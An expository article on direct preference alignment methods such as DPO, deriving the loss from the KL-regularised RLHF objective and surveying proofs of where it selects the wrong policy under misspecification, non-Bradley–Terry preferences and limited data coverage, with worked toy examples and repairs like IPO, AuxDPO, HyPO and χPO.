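# Limits of direct preference alignment methods as reward optimisers

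## How direct methods replace reward optimisation with a classification loss

Direct preference alignment methods train a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has picked the better one. Training shifts the language model towards the preferred answer and away from the other. The best-known of these methods is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

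DPO replaces a longer procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first use the comparisons to fit a reward model, a network that scores the quality of any answer. They then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers with high scores. DPO drops both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, and trains the language model with an ordinary classification loss. This makes it much easier to run, and Lambert considers that lower barrier to entry DPO's most important effect in the textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms*.

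Direct methods can replace reward optimisation with a classification loss because one particular reward problem has an exact solution that fits on one line. Most reward problems have no such solution. Understanding the limits of direct methods requires knowing which problem this is and what its solution depends on.

### The pipeline that DPO shortens

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word piece), given the text so far. The probability of a whole answer, or completion, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, which gives a probability distribution π(y|x) over completions y for each prompt x.

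RLHF usually has three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pre-trained model on good examples of the task and keep a frozen copy of the result as the reference policy, π_ref. Next they sample pairs of completions from this model, ask raters which is better, and fit a reward model to their choices. The reward model is often the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. In the third phase, the policy generates completions, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning updates the policy to raise the scores.

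Turning verdicts into numbers takes an assumption about how raters choose. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that y₁ beats y₂ depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Two answers with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and a lead of three points gives it a 95 per cent chance. Developers fit the reward model by searching for the parameters that make the raters' actual choices most probable. The loss on one comparison is −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l is the rejected one.

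The third phase is the hardest because text consists of discrete tokens, and developers cannot differentiate the reward with respect to them. Developers instead use policy-gradient methods, which sample completions, score them, and raise the probability of the tokens in the good ones.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), alternates between sampling from the current policy and making several passes of updates over those samples. It clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability, so that moving the ratio more than, say, 20 per cent from its starting value of 1 brings no further gain in the objective. The size and direction of each update depend on the token's advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than a learned value function predicted.

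Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps a very similar loss but drops the value function. It samples a group of completions for each prompt and normalises their scores using the group's mean and standard deviation. This avoids holding another set of model weights in memory, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, but it usually requires far more samples per prompt.

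### One objective and its exact solution

Reinforcement learning in RLHF does not simply chase reward. The objective is

expected reward − β × KL( π ‖ π_ref ),

averaged over prompts. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has drifted from the reference policy; it is zero when the two are identical. The number β sets the price of drift. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

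Now fix one prompt. The KL divergence is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over completions sampled from π. The whole objective is therefore an average, over those same completions, of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum. Moving the reward inside the logarithm then gives

log( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ).

The denominator is nearly a probability distribution over completions. The only trouble is that its values do not add up to one, and dividing by their sum fixes that. The sum is the partition function,

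Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β),

and the distribution that results is

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

In these terms, the quantity to minimise is KL( π ‖ π_r ) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π. The first is never negative and reaches zero only when π and π_r are the same distribution, so π_r is the unique optimal policy. This is the optimal-policy formula, which multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of the response's reward divided by β, then rescales. Rafailov and colleagues credit the result to work that predates DPO.

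The formula can't be used for training by itself, because Z(x) sums over every possible completion. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 completions that are 100 tokens long.

### From the solution to the loss

DPO uses the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

This expresses any reward through its own optimal policy, apart from the last term, which still nobody can compute. But a Bradley–Terry comparison involves two completions to the same prompt. Z(x) is the same number for both, so the subtraction removes it:

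P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( β log( π_r(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β log( π_r(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ) ).

The raters' choices now depend on two policies and on nothing else. The remaining step is to put the policy in training, π_θ, where π_r stood, and to adjust it until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. The DPO loss on one comparison is

L = −log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ).

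The DPO loss has the same form as the reward model's loss, but with β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) in place of the reward model's output. This term is the implicit reward, written r̂(x, y) from here on. DPO therefore does fit a reward model, in the form of a language model, a point Lambert thinks people often misunderstand. The loss is a classification loss because it is the logistic regression loss, applied to comparisons with known binary labels.

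The gradient of the loss shows what a training step does:

∇L = −β σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ) × ( ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x) ).

The bracket on the right raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. The factor in front scales this update. It is close to one when the loser's implicit reward is much higher than the winner's, and close to zero when it is much lower. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

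The loss takes only a few lines of code. For each pair, the program adds up the token log-probabilities of the winning and losing answers under both the policy and the reference policy, which gives four numbers. The reference policy never changes, so developers can compute its two numbers in advance, which Lambert says halves peak memory use. If the comparisons use another model's answers, Rafailov and colleagues advise fine-tuning on the winning answers first, so that the reference policy at least resembles the model that produced the data.

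Other methods use the same pairs and the same gap in log-ratios as DPO but apply a different loss. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two of them alongside DPO. Identity policy optimisation (IPO) uses a squared error to pull the gap towards a fixed target, 1/(2β). Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) increases the gap only until β times the gap reaches one.

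### Three completions, worked through

Suppose that a prompt has only three possible completions, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and β is 1. Then

Z = 0.5 × e¹ + 0.3 × e² + 0.2 × e⁰ ≈ 1.359 + 2.217 + 0.200 ≈ 3.776.

Dividing each of the three terms by Z gives the optimal policy. The implicit reward is the logarithm of the ratio of each optimal probability to its reference probability.

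| Completion | Reference probability | True reward | Optimal probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.360 | −0.329 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.587 | 0.671 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.053 | −1.329 |

The optimal policy still writes A more than a third of the time, although B is clearly better, because the penalty discourages drift from the reference policy. A policy that always answered B would get a reward of 2 but a penalty of log(1/0.3), about 1.204, for a net value of 0.796. The unchanged reference policy does better, with a reward of 1.1 and no penalty. The optimal policy gets a reward of about 1.534 and a penalty of 0.205, for a net value of 1.329. The result depends heavily on β, which scales the penalty. At β = 0.1 the optimal policy answers B more than 99.99 per cent of the time, while at β = 10 it stays close to the reference policy, with probabilities of 0.494, 0.327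 and 0.179.

Each implicit reward is lower than the true reward by the same amount, log Z ≈ 1.329, so the differences between rewards are correct. B's reward is 1 higher than A's, and A's is 1 higher than C's.

The average gradient of the DPO loss is also zero at this policy, as the pair A and B shows. Under Bradley–Terry, raters pick B 73.1 per cent of the time. Each time they do, the gradient raises B relative to A with weight σ(−1), or 0.269. In the other 26.9 per cent of cases, it raises A relative to B with weight 0.731. The two products are equal, so the effects cancel. At the start of training, every implicit reward is zero and every weight is 0.5, so the effects do not cancel and the more frequent winner gains.

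The missing 1.329 does no harm because it depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues class two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, f(x). For instance, adding 10 to all three rewards in the example leaves the odds of every comparison unchanged, because the 10 cancels in the subtraction. The optimal policy also stays the same, because each numerator and Z grow by the same factor, e¹⁰. So f(x) can't be inferred from comparisons, and the optimal policy doesn't depend on it.

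*Direct Preference Optimization* proves that, if β is positive and the reference policy gives every completion some probability, each class of equivalent rewards (those that differ only by a function of the prompt) contains exactly one reward of the form β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), the one for which Z(x) equals 1. Implicit rewards therefore cannot be compared across prompts. A value of 0.7 on one prompt and 0.2 on another does not make the first answer better than the second. The same is true of a separate reward model trained only on comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

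### Whole answers and single tokens

The analysis so far treats a completion as one indivisible choice. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this set-up a bandit, after the slot machine, because each episode consists of pulling one arm and collecting one payout. Here the prompt is the situation, each possible completion is an arm, and the reward is the payout.

A language model generates text one token at a time, so each token can also be treated as an action in a state formed by the text so far. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) points out that explicit-reward training mixes this description with the one that treats the whole completion as a single action. The reward model scores the finished completion, so the reward arrives only at the last token, but PPO fits a value function and makes its updates token by token. For a 300-token answer, the value function has to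 predict the one final score at 300 positions.

DPO was first derived in the bandit setting, which treats a whole completion as a single action. The log-probability of a completion is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so in each update the same weight scales the gradient for every token in both the preferred and rejected completions. The same loss can also be derived token by token, under its own assumptions.

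### What the shortcut leaves out

Reward optimisation as a general practice includes several things that have no place in this derivation.

- During plain DPO training, nobody samples from the policy. The pairs sit in a fixed data set, and other models often wrote them. If the policy drifts towards a new kind of answer, no rater ever sees one. Guo and colleagues distinguish two gaps here: the policy may differ from the data's author at the outset, and it moves further away as training goes on. Under PPO or GRPO an unexpectedly good answer can turn up in a sample, score well and become common. That is exploration, and a fixed data set rules it out.

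- There is no estimate of how well a half-finished answer is going, and so no way to work out which step earned or lost the reward. If a proof of twenty lines fails at line 17, the loss pushes down all twenty, apart from any opening that the winning proof shares word for word, where the two pushes cancel. This gap does not neatly separate direct methods from the rest. GRPO has no value function either, and when it has only a final score it gives every token of a completion the same advantage.

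- The optimal-policy formula ranges over all distributions, and a real network can represent only some of them. When π_r is not among them, the objective still defines a best compromise, namely the available policy with the highest reward net of the penalty. The DPO loss may settle on a different one.

- A separate reward model can score answers that no rater has seen, including answers to new prompts. In the original DPO experiments on summarising Reddit posts, PPO made use of extra prompts without labels, and DPO did not. One can compute the implicit reward of any text, but the DPO loss uses it only on the recorded pairs.

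- Text is predictable in one narrow sense: the state after a token is the old text plus that token. A conversation with a user, a web search or a game brings in outcomes that the policy does not choose. Applied to whole episodes, the optimal-policy formula would raise the probability of every high-reward outcome, lucky ones included, and no policy can make itself luckier.

- Z(x) cancels only because there are two completions to subtract. A single score, a thumbs-up or a passed unit test leaves β log Z(x) standing in the equation. In the example, knowing that B has reward 2 does not fix how far to raise its probability; for that one also needs the 1.329. Researchers have found ways to train on such feedback, but they need some other means of dealing with the extra term.

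### Online DPO

Online DPO adds the sampling that offline DPO, which trains on a fixed data set, lacks. Guo and colleagues repeat three steps throughout training: draw two completions to a prompt from the current policy, ask a large language model which is better, and take a gradient step on the DPO loss. The formula for the loss does not change. In the version that *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives, the only difference is that the pairs come from the current policy.

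Online DPO is still not a policy-gradient method. Guo and colleagues treat the sampled answers and the verdict as fixed data when they compute the gradient, so the update ignores how changing the parameters would alter which answers the policy generates next, an effect that policy-gradient methods are designed to estimate.

Some developers refresh the preference pairs once per round instead of at every training step. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a model with eight billion parameters writes 16 responses to each prompt, DPO trains it on preference data from those responses, and the updated model starts the next round.

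The labeller can also be a reward model, in which case "direct" describes only the loss rather than the whole procedure. Guo and colleagues object that such a reward model is trained on older answers but used to score new ones, which brings back part of the mismatch between data and policy.

### What the proof covers

DPO provably ends at π_r, the same policy that perfect reinforcement learning on a perfectly fitted reward would reach, if four conditions hold: raters choose as Bradley–Terry describes, there are unlimited comparisons covering every completion, the policy can represent any distribution, and training finds the global minimum of the loss. Lambert is describing this ideal case when he writes that DPO "steps exactly to the solution".

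The theorem describes the shared optimum, which real training runs don't reach because they have finite data and an imperfect network. In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of drift in a test on film reviews, even when PPO had access to the true reward. Both methods were maximising the same objective, so the difference must have come from the optimisation. Lambert, going by several later comparisons, rates direct methods slightly lower. The theorem is compatible with either result, so it doesn't favour either method. The DPO paper left open how its policies generalise to unfamiliar inputs compared with policies from an explicit reward, and it tested models only up to six billion parameters.

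## Proofs about when the optimal-policy formula picks the wrong policy

Theorists have dropped, one at a time, three of the four conditions behind DPO's guarantee: that the policy can represent any distribution, that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the comparisons cover every completion. They mostly use toy problems with two or three answers, where they can calculate the policy DPO picks and the correct one exactly and see where they differ. Most of the failures have a proposed repair, but each repair has a drawback.

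### A policy that cannot express the reward

Completions vastly outnumber the parameters of any network, so no network can give every completion exactly the probability in the formula. Each setting of the parameters yields one policy with its own implicit reward. The true reward normally matches none of these implicit rewards, even after allowing for a shift that depends only on the prompt and so doesn't affect comparisons. Statisticians call this misspecification.

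Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove where DPO goes in that case. Given unlimited comparisons, it settles on the parameters that minimise

Σ n(y, y′) × KL( P*(y beats y′) ‖ P_θ(y beats y′) ),

where the sum runs over pairs of answers. P* is the raters' true probability of choosing y, P_θ is the probability that the implicit reward predicts, and n(y, y′) is how often the data compare that pair. This is a projection. DPO finds the expressible reward nearest to the true one, with distance measured in choice probabilities and weighted by how often each pair came up. If the true reward is expressible, the distance is zero and the weights are irrelevant. Otherwise the weights decide where DPO lands, and nothing in the sum refers to how much reward the resulting policy earns.

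Their example has a single prompt and three answers with true rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. The policy starts at θ = 0, where all three answers are equally likely and the mean reward is 2. Raising θ makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. The second answer is the best, so θ should fall.

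In this family, the implicit reward of the first answer exceeds that of the third by βθ. Suppose β is 10 and raters compare only the first answer with the third. The true rewards of those two answers differ by 1, so DPO sets 10θ = 1, which gives θ = 0.1. This matches the raters' preferences perfectly, but changing θ also lowers the probability of the second answer, which no rater saw, and the mean reward drops to 1.968. The outcomes for other choices of pairs, at the same β, are as follows.

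| Training | θ | Mean reward | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| DPO, first against third only | 0.100 | 1.968 | 1.935 |
| DPO, second against third only | −0.200 | 2.073 | 1.941 |
| DPO, first against second only | −0.050 | 2.017 | 2.009 |
| DPO, all three pairs equally often | −0.043 | 2.014 | 2.008 |
| Direct maximisation of the true objective | −0.053 | 2.018 | 2.009 |

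DPO fails differently when the comparisons include only the second and third answers. It moves the policy in the right direction but four times too far, and the penalty for drift exceeds the gain in reward. Direct maximisation can't end below 2, because the reference policy is always available at no penalty.

The losses in the table are small because β = 10 keeps every policy close to the starting policy. At β = 1, DPO trained only on comparisons of the first and third answers reaches θ = 1 and a mean reward of 1.845, while direct maximisation reaches about 2.42.

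Nobody would build a data set out of a single pair, and with balanced pairs DPO comes close to the best value in this example. But balancing the pairs isn't the right choice in general, and a developer who knew which proportions would produce the best policy would already know the true reward. Gopalan and colleagues also stress that the example makes strong assumptions that favour DPO: unlimited data, raters who follow Bradley–Terry exactly, and an optimiser that finds the true minimum.

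Their repair, AuxDPO, relies on the fact that for a limited policy, many different rewards lead to the same best policy. Near the start of the example, changing θ only swaps probability between the first and second answers. The best θ therefore depends on the gap between their rewards, and adding the same amount to both changes nothing. Neither does adding any amount to the third. AuxDPO attaches an extra trainable number to each answer in the data, adds it to the implicit reward inside the DPO loss, and restricts these numbers to adjustments of this harmless kind. The true rewards then split as

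(2, 3, 1) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (2.5, 2.5, 1).

The first part is the implicit reward at θ = −0.05, which is Gopalan and colleagues' approximation to the best value, and the second part is the harmless adjustment. Since the sum fits every comparison exactly, the pair counts no longer affect the result. However, the comparisons must link all three answers. If raters compare only the first and third, the extra numbers can account for the whole gap and leave θ undetermined.

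For n comparisons, AuxDPO needs 2n extra variables and a penalty term that only approximately keeps them within the harmless set. The penalty uses the gradient of the reference policy's log-probability for every answer in the data. The guarantee holds only for sufficiently large β, when the policy stays near its starting point.

Gopalan and colleagues report large gains for AuxDPO in their own tests. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with ten options per question, the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model scored 25.4 per cent before preference training. After training on UltraFeedback, a general-purpose preference data set, it scored 27.1 with DPO, 31.7 with IPO and 39.3 with AuxDPO. The differences were smaller after training on part of the exam itself, with scores of 46.6 for DPO, 47.2 for IPO and 52.0 for AuxDPO. They also tested whether a model gave the right answer a higher score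 than a wrong one. On this measure AuxDPO always beat DPO, but IPO beat AuxDPO for a one-billion-parameter Llama model tested on MMLU-Pro after training on UltraFeedback. The main results are evidence that AuxDPO improves on DPO, but they include no run with an explicit reward, so they don't show how close AuxDPO gets to the policy it is meant to recover.

### When the reward model is the weaker part

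A separate reward model also has limited capacity, and developers often make it smaller than the policy. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) cite a well-known case in which a reward model with 6 billion parameters was used to train a policy with 175 billion. For each combination of strong and weak models, they work out which method produces the better policy given unlimited data, as measured by true reward minus the KL penalty. A class of reward models is strong if it contains the true reward, and a class of policies is strong if it contains the optimal policy.

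| Reward model | Policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | Both methods reach the optimum |
| Strong | Weak | Explicit reward never loses and sometimes wins |
| Weak | Strong | DPO never loses and sometimes wins |
| Weak | Weak, with the same expressible rewards | The two tie, and online DPO can beat both |
| Weak | Weak, with one class richer than the other | Either can win |

The second and third rows both come from one problem with three possible answers. Two are good, with reward 1, and one is bad, with reward 0. The reference policy is uniform. In the weak policy class, the probability of the bad answer always equals the geometric mean of the good answers' probabilities, so a policy can make the bad answer less likely only by favouring one good answer over the other.

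Direct maximisation does exactly that. At β = 0.1 it puts nearly everything on one good answer, for a reward of almost 1, a penalty of about 0.11 and a net value of about 0.89. DPO doesn't move. Raters split evenly between the two good answers, which counts against favouring either, and the comparisons with the bad answer pull θ equally hard in opposite directions. So DPO stays at the uniform policy, with a value of 0.667, whatever the size of the reward and whatever β is. (When β is above one third, the uniform policy happens to be the best one available, and the disagreement disappears.)

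If the same constraint applies to the reward model and the policy is unrestricted, the bad answer's reward must equal the average of the two good answers' rewards. The best fit to the comparisons then gives all three answers the same reward. Reinforcement learning can't improve the policy with a constant reward, so explicit-reward training stays at 0.667. DPO fits the comparisons without this constraint and reaches the true optimum, about 0.959.

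When both the policy and the reward model are weak, which method does better depends on incidental details of the set-up. In one of Shi and colleagues' constructions, the only available reward model wrongly ranks one good answer far above the other. This error breaks the tie, and explicit-reward training scores 0.729 against DPO's 0.667. In another, the reward model is richer than the policy and ranks all three answers correctly, but it doubles the gaps between them. Reinforcement learning then moves the policy about twice as far as it should, and DPO does better.

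Fresh samples don't reliably help when the limitation lies in the policy. Shi and colleagues set the good rewards to 12 and β to 1, and ran online DPO with a sampler designed to bring its gradient close to that of the true objective. The training converged to the same poor policy as offline DPO. They showed this by computing the gradients numerically and have no analytic proof.

They also tried to reproduce the pattern in GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019. Another GPT-2 model that scores harmlessness served as the true reward, so the experimenters could measure it exactly. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by freezing everything except its last block and output layer. Over three random seeds, explicit-reward training did better than online DPO when only the policy was weak, and worse when only the reward model was weak.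 It also did worse when both were weak, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the reward model being even weaker than the policy. These results match the direction the theory predicts. But freezing layers is only one way to limit a model, so the experiment gives little evidence about how limited a full-size model is when every layer can train.

### How many comparisons each method needs

With finite data, a method can fail even though its model class contains the right answer, simply because there are too many parameters to estimate. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare the two methods on this score. They assume rewards that are linear in d_R features and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d_P features, up to normalisation. Their yardstick is the shortfall in plain reward, with no penalty subtracted. Both methods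 pay a common price for staying near the reference policy. On top of that, and ignoring constants and logarithms, n comparisons leave an error of

√(d_R / n) for explicit-reward training, and d_P / (βn) for DPO.

Setting β to √(d_P / n) makes DPO's error √(d_P / n), so DPO has the smaller error if the policy is simpler than the reward, and reward learning does if the reward is simpler. If the reward has 100 relevant features, the policy has 10,000 and there are a million preference comparisons, the error is about 0.01 for reward learning and 0.1 for DPO.

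The ranking changes when the true reward isn't linear. Explicit-reward training then has a fixed extra error that more data can't remove. DPO's extra error is β times a KL divergence, and Nika and colleagues argue that a developer can control it by tuning β. But tuning β doesn't help in the three-answer problem, where DPO stays at the uniform policy for every β and its mean reward stays a third below the best.

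Shi and colleagues find a gap even when the reward model and the policy have the same number of parameters. In their task, a model writes two tokens. The reward is a weighted sum of features, and only k of the d weights that apply to the first token are non-zero, with k much smaller than d. Learning the reward model only requires finding those k weights. The policy is harder to learn because it must choose the first token before the second exists, so the right probability for a first token depends on both its own reward and how good the second tokens that could follow it are. The contribution from the second tokens combines the reward with the reference policy's probabilities, and it generally makes all d weights non-zero in the policy.

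The error here is the average squared mistake in the reward gaps between the answers in the data. For reward learning it is at most of the order of √(k log d / n), while for DPO it is at least of the order of d / n. With d = 1,000, k = 5 and n = 5,000 comparisons, and ignoring constants, these bounds are about 0.08 for reward learning and 0.2 for DPO.

The reward learner gets its good rate from an estimator with an extra penalty that favours sparse weights, which the standard reward-model loss lacks. Also, because d / n shrinks faster than √(k log d / n), the two bounds prove an advantage only while n is below roughly d² / (k log d), or about 29,000 comparisons in this example. Explicit-reward training has a weaker guarantee for the value of the final policy than for the accuracy of the reward, with a bound that falls only with the fourth root of n.

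The accompanying GPT-2 experiment used between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, labelled either for which answer was better or for which was safer. Shi and colleagues trained one copy of the model with DPO and another as an ordinary reward model, then checked how well each ranked answers. The ordinary reward model outperformed DPO as the data became scarcer, on both kinds of label. This fits the theorem, though we can't tell from an experiment like this whether sparsity was the reason.

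### Preferences that are certain or circular

The Bradley–Terry model converts the probability that one response beats another into a difference between their rewards, and this difference grows without limit as the probability approaches one. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows how this makes the KL penalty ineffective.

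Suppose raters always prefer one answer to another. No finite reward gap gives a preference probability of exactly one, so the fitted gap is infinite. It is still infinite after dividing by β, so the optimal-policy formula gives the losing answer zero probability whatever β is. On a single pair with a fixed winner, the DPO loss is −log σ(βh), where h is the winner's log( π_θ / π_ref ) minus the loser's. This loss keeps falling as h grows, and a larger β only makes it get close to zero at a smaller h.

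Raters are rarely that consistent, but data sets make them appear so. If 80 per cent of people prefer the first answer, three raters will all pick it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.512). A typical preference data set records only one verdict per pair, so the observed frequency is always zero or one. A flexible enough policy can then fit each verdict separately and push h towards infinity on every pair. In a small simulation with three strictly ranked answers, Azar and colleagues found that DPO ended up always giving the top answer, at every value of β they tried.

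RLHF has the same flaw in principle, since fitting the same data exactly would also require infinite rewards. Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF avoids this in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which makes it underfit and return finite scores. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit. This contrast is based on practice rather than a theorem, and developers can get some of the same protection by stopping DPO early.

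The IPO loss, which trains towards a fixed gap, is their remedy. It comes from a change of objective. In place of reward, which under Bradley–Terry is a log-odds, IPO maximises the plain probability of beating an answer drawn from the data, minus the usual penalty. Log-odds overvalue near-certainty: going from a 99 to a 99.9 per cent chance of winning adds 2.31 to them, while going from 50 to 60 per cent adds only 0.41. A probability can't exceed one, so the thing being maximised stays bounded and the penalty keeps its grip. For recorded comparisons this leads to the loss

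( h − 1/(2β) )²,

which punishes a gap that is too wide as well as one that is too narrow. Take two answers, a uniform reference policy, and raters who always prefer the first. DPO gives the first answer probability 1 at any β. IPO gives it σ(1/(2β)), which is 0.51 at β = 10, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.993 at β = 0.1.

The trade-off is that if raters do follow Bradley–Terry, IPO no longer optimises for the policy with the highest reward net of the penalty. An answer that leads by 5 points of reward wins 99.3 per cent of comparisons and one that leads by 10 wins 99.995 per cent, so IPO treats the two leads almost alike. Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on problems with a handful of answers. In later exam results from Gopalan and colleagues, IPO scored well ahead of DPO after general training but barely ahead after training on the exam.

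Cyclic preferences also violate Bradley–Terry. If A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, no set of rewards reproduces the choices. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit gives all three the same reward, whether it is found by a reward model or by DPO. Neither method has an advantage here, because Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy whether or not Bradley–Terry holds, as long as a best-fitting finite reward exists and the policy is unrestricted.

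### Answers that the data leave out

Preference data give no direct information about answers that never appear in a comparison. Suppose there are three possible answers, the data compare only the first two, and the reference policy gives those two a probability of one half each and the third almost none. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the first two probabilities, so a policy with probabilities 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9 has the same loss as one with 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If the reference probability of the third answer is one in a million, the first policy has a KL divergence from the reference of about 12. If that probability is zero, the divergence is infinite.

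Reinforcement learning detects such drift because it measures the penalty on samples from the policy itself. If the policy writes the third answer nine times in ten, that answer will appear in the samples almost immediately and incur the penalty. Plain DPO lacks this check because it never samples from the policy.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turn this into a theorem about coverage, assuming that the reference policy also generated the data. Global coverage means that, for some constant C, no policy makes any answer more than C times as likely as the reference policy does. This holds if the reference policy gives every possible answer a probability of at least 1/C. They prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee that it reaches the optimal policy. For RLHF, local coverage is enough, meaning that the bound need only hold for policies within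 a given KL divergence of the reference.

Global coverage is almost impossible to achieve for text, because a sensible reference policy gives most strings of tokens a tiny probability, which makes C enormous. Gopalan and colleagues note that Song and colleagues' counterexample shows that a bad policy can have an implicit reward close to the true one, but it is unclear whether DPO would ever output that policy. Similarly, in the example with three answers, a tie in the loss doesn't by itself shift probability to the third.

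Good coverage also doesn't guarantee success. In the θ example, the uniform reference policy gives each answer a probability of one third, so C is 3 and coverage is as good as it can be. DPO still ends up with a worse policy than it started with, because the failure comes from the limited set of distributions the policy can represent.

Song and colleagues' fix, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), keeps the DPO loss on the recorded pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated on fresh samples from the policy. The samples need no labels or reward model, but the policy must generate text during training, which plain DPO avoids. They report that when summarising Reddit posts, HyPO scored higher than DPO in GPT-4 evaluations and stayed closer to the reference policy, and that it also did better on general chat benchmarks.

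### Replacing the KL penalty

Even a KL penalty measured on the policy's own samples constrains the policy only loosely. Song and colleagues calculate that when the divergence is ε, an answer with probability p under the policy can be up to about exp(ε/p) times as likely as under the reference policy. With ε = 1 and p = 0.05, that is e²⁰, or roughly 485 million times. The reward estimate for such an answer would be based on almost no data.

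Other penalties are possible, and DPO's cancellation survives the switch. Write z for the ratio π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x), and let the penalty be β times the average of f(z) under the reference policy, where f is a convex function. The KL divergence is the case f(z) = z log z. At the best policy, any answer with positive probability satisfies

r(x, y) = β f′(z) + λ(x),

where f′ is the derivative of f and λ(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. It plays the part that β log Z(x) plays under KL, and it cancels in the same way. The loss can therefore stay as it is, except that f′(z) replaces log z.

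The optimal policy does change. Under KL, z is the exponential of the reward (after subtracting the constant and dividing by β), so modest differences in reward become very large differences in probability. The χ² divergence penalises the square of z − 1. Adding half of it to the KL penalty replaces log z with z + log z, so for large z, z grows only in proportion to the reward. Where KL alone would give z = e²⁰, the combined penalty gives about 17. The log z term stops z from reaching zero, where the equation above would no longer hold.

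Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, introduce χPO, a one-line change to DPO based on χ² regularisation, and prove that it needs much weaker data coverage than DPO. Its guarantee depends on single-policy concentrability, which for a target policy π* is the sum over answers of π*(y)² / π_data(y), averaged over prompts, where π_data is the distribution that generated the answers in the data. DPO's guarantee depends on the largest value of this quantity over all policies.

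The two can be far apart. Suppose the data contain three answers with frequencies 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01. A policy that always gives the first answer has a concentrability of 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The largest value over all policies is 1/0.01, or 100, for the policy that always gives the rare answer. A method whose guarantee depends on the first number can compete with any policy that the data cover well, even if other answers are rare.

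A penalty that caps the ratio of the learned policy's probabilities to the reference policy's holds back falsely promising answers, but it also holds back real improvements that the reference policy rarely produces. If an excellent answer has a reference probability of one in a million, a cap of 17 limits its probability to 17 in a million.

### When other models wrote the data

χPO's guarantee has a practical catch: it assumes that the reference policy generated the answers in the data. Many data sets break this assumption. UltraFeedback, for instance, collects answers from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, and nobody outside OpenAI can look up the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to its answers.

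Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, offer a method without this requirement, called pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimisation (PEPO). It splits the comparisons into separate subsets and trains one policy on each, using small add-on weights and a DPO loss shifted so that a given win rate implies a slightly smaller gap in reward. To generate an answer, PEPO corrects the policies' probabilities to put them on a common scale, takes the lowest one for each possible answer, and renormalises.

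Ignoring that correction, suppose that two policies give three answers the probabilities (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.01, 0.59). The minimum for each answer is 0.4, 0.01 and 0.1, and dividing by the total of 0.51 gives about 0.78, 0.02 and 0.20. The first answer, which has a high probability under both policies, ends up with a higher probability than either policy gave it. The second and third answers each have a high probability under only one policy, and both end up well below that probability.

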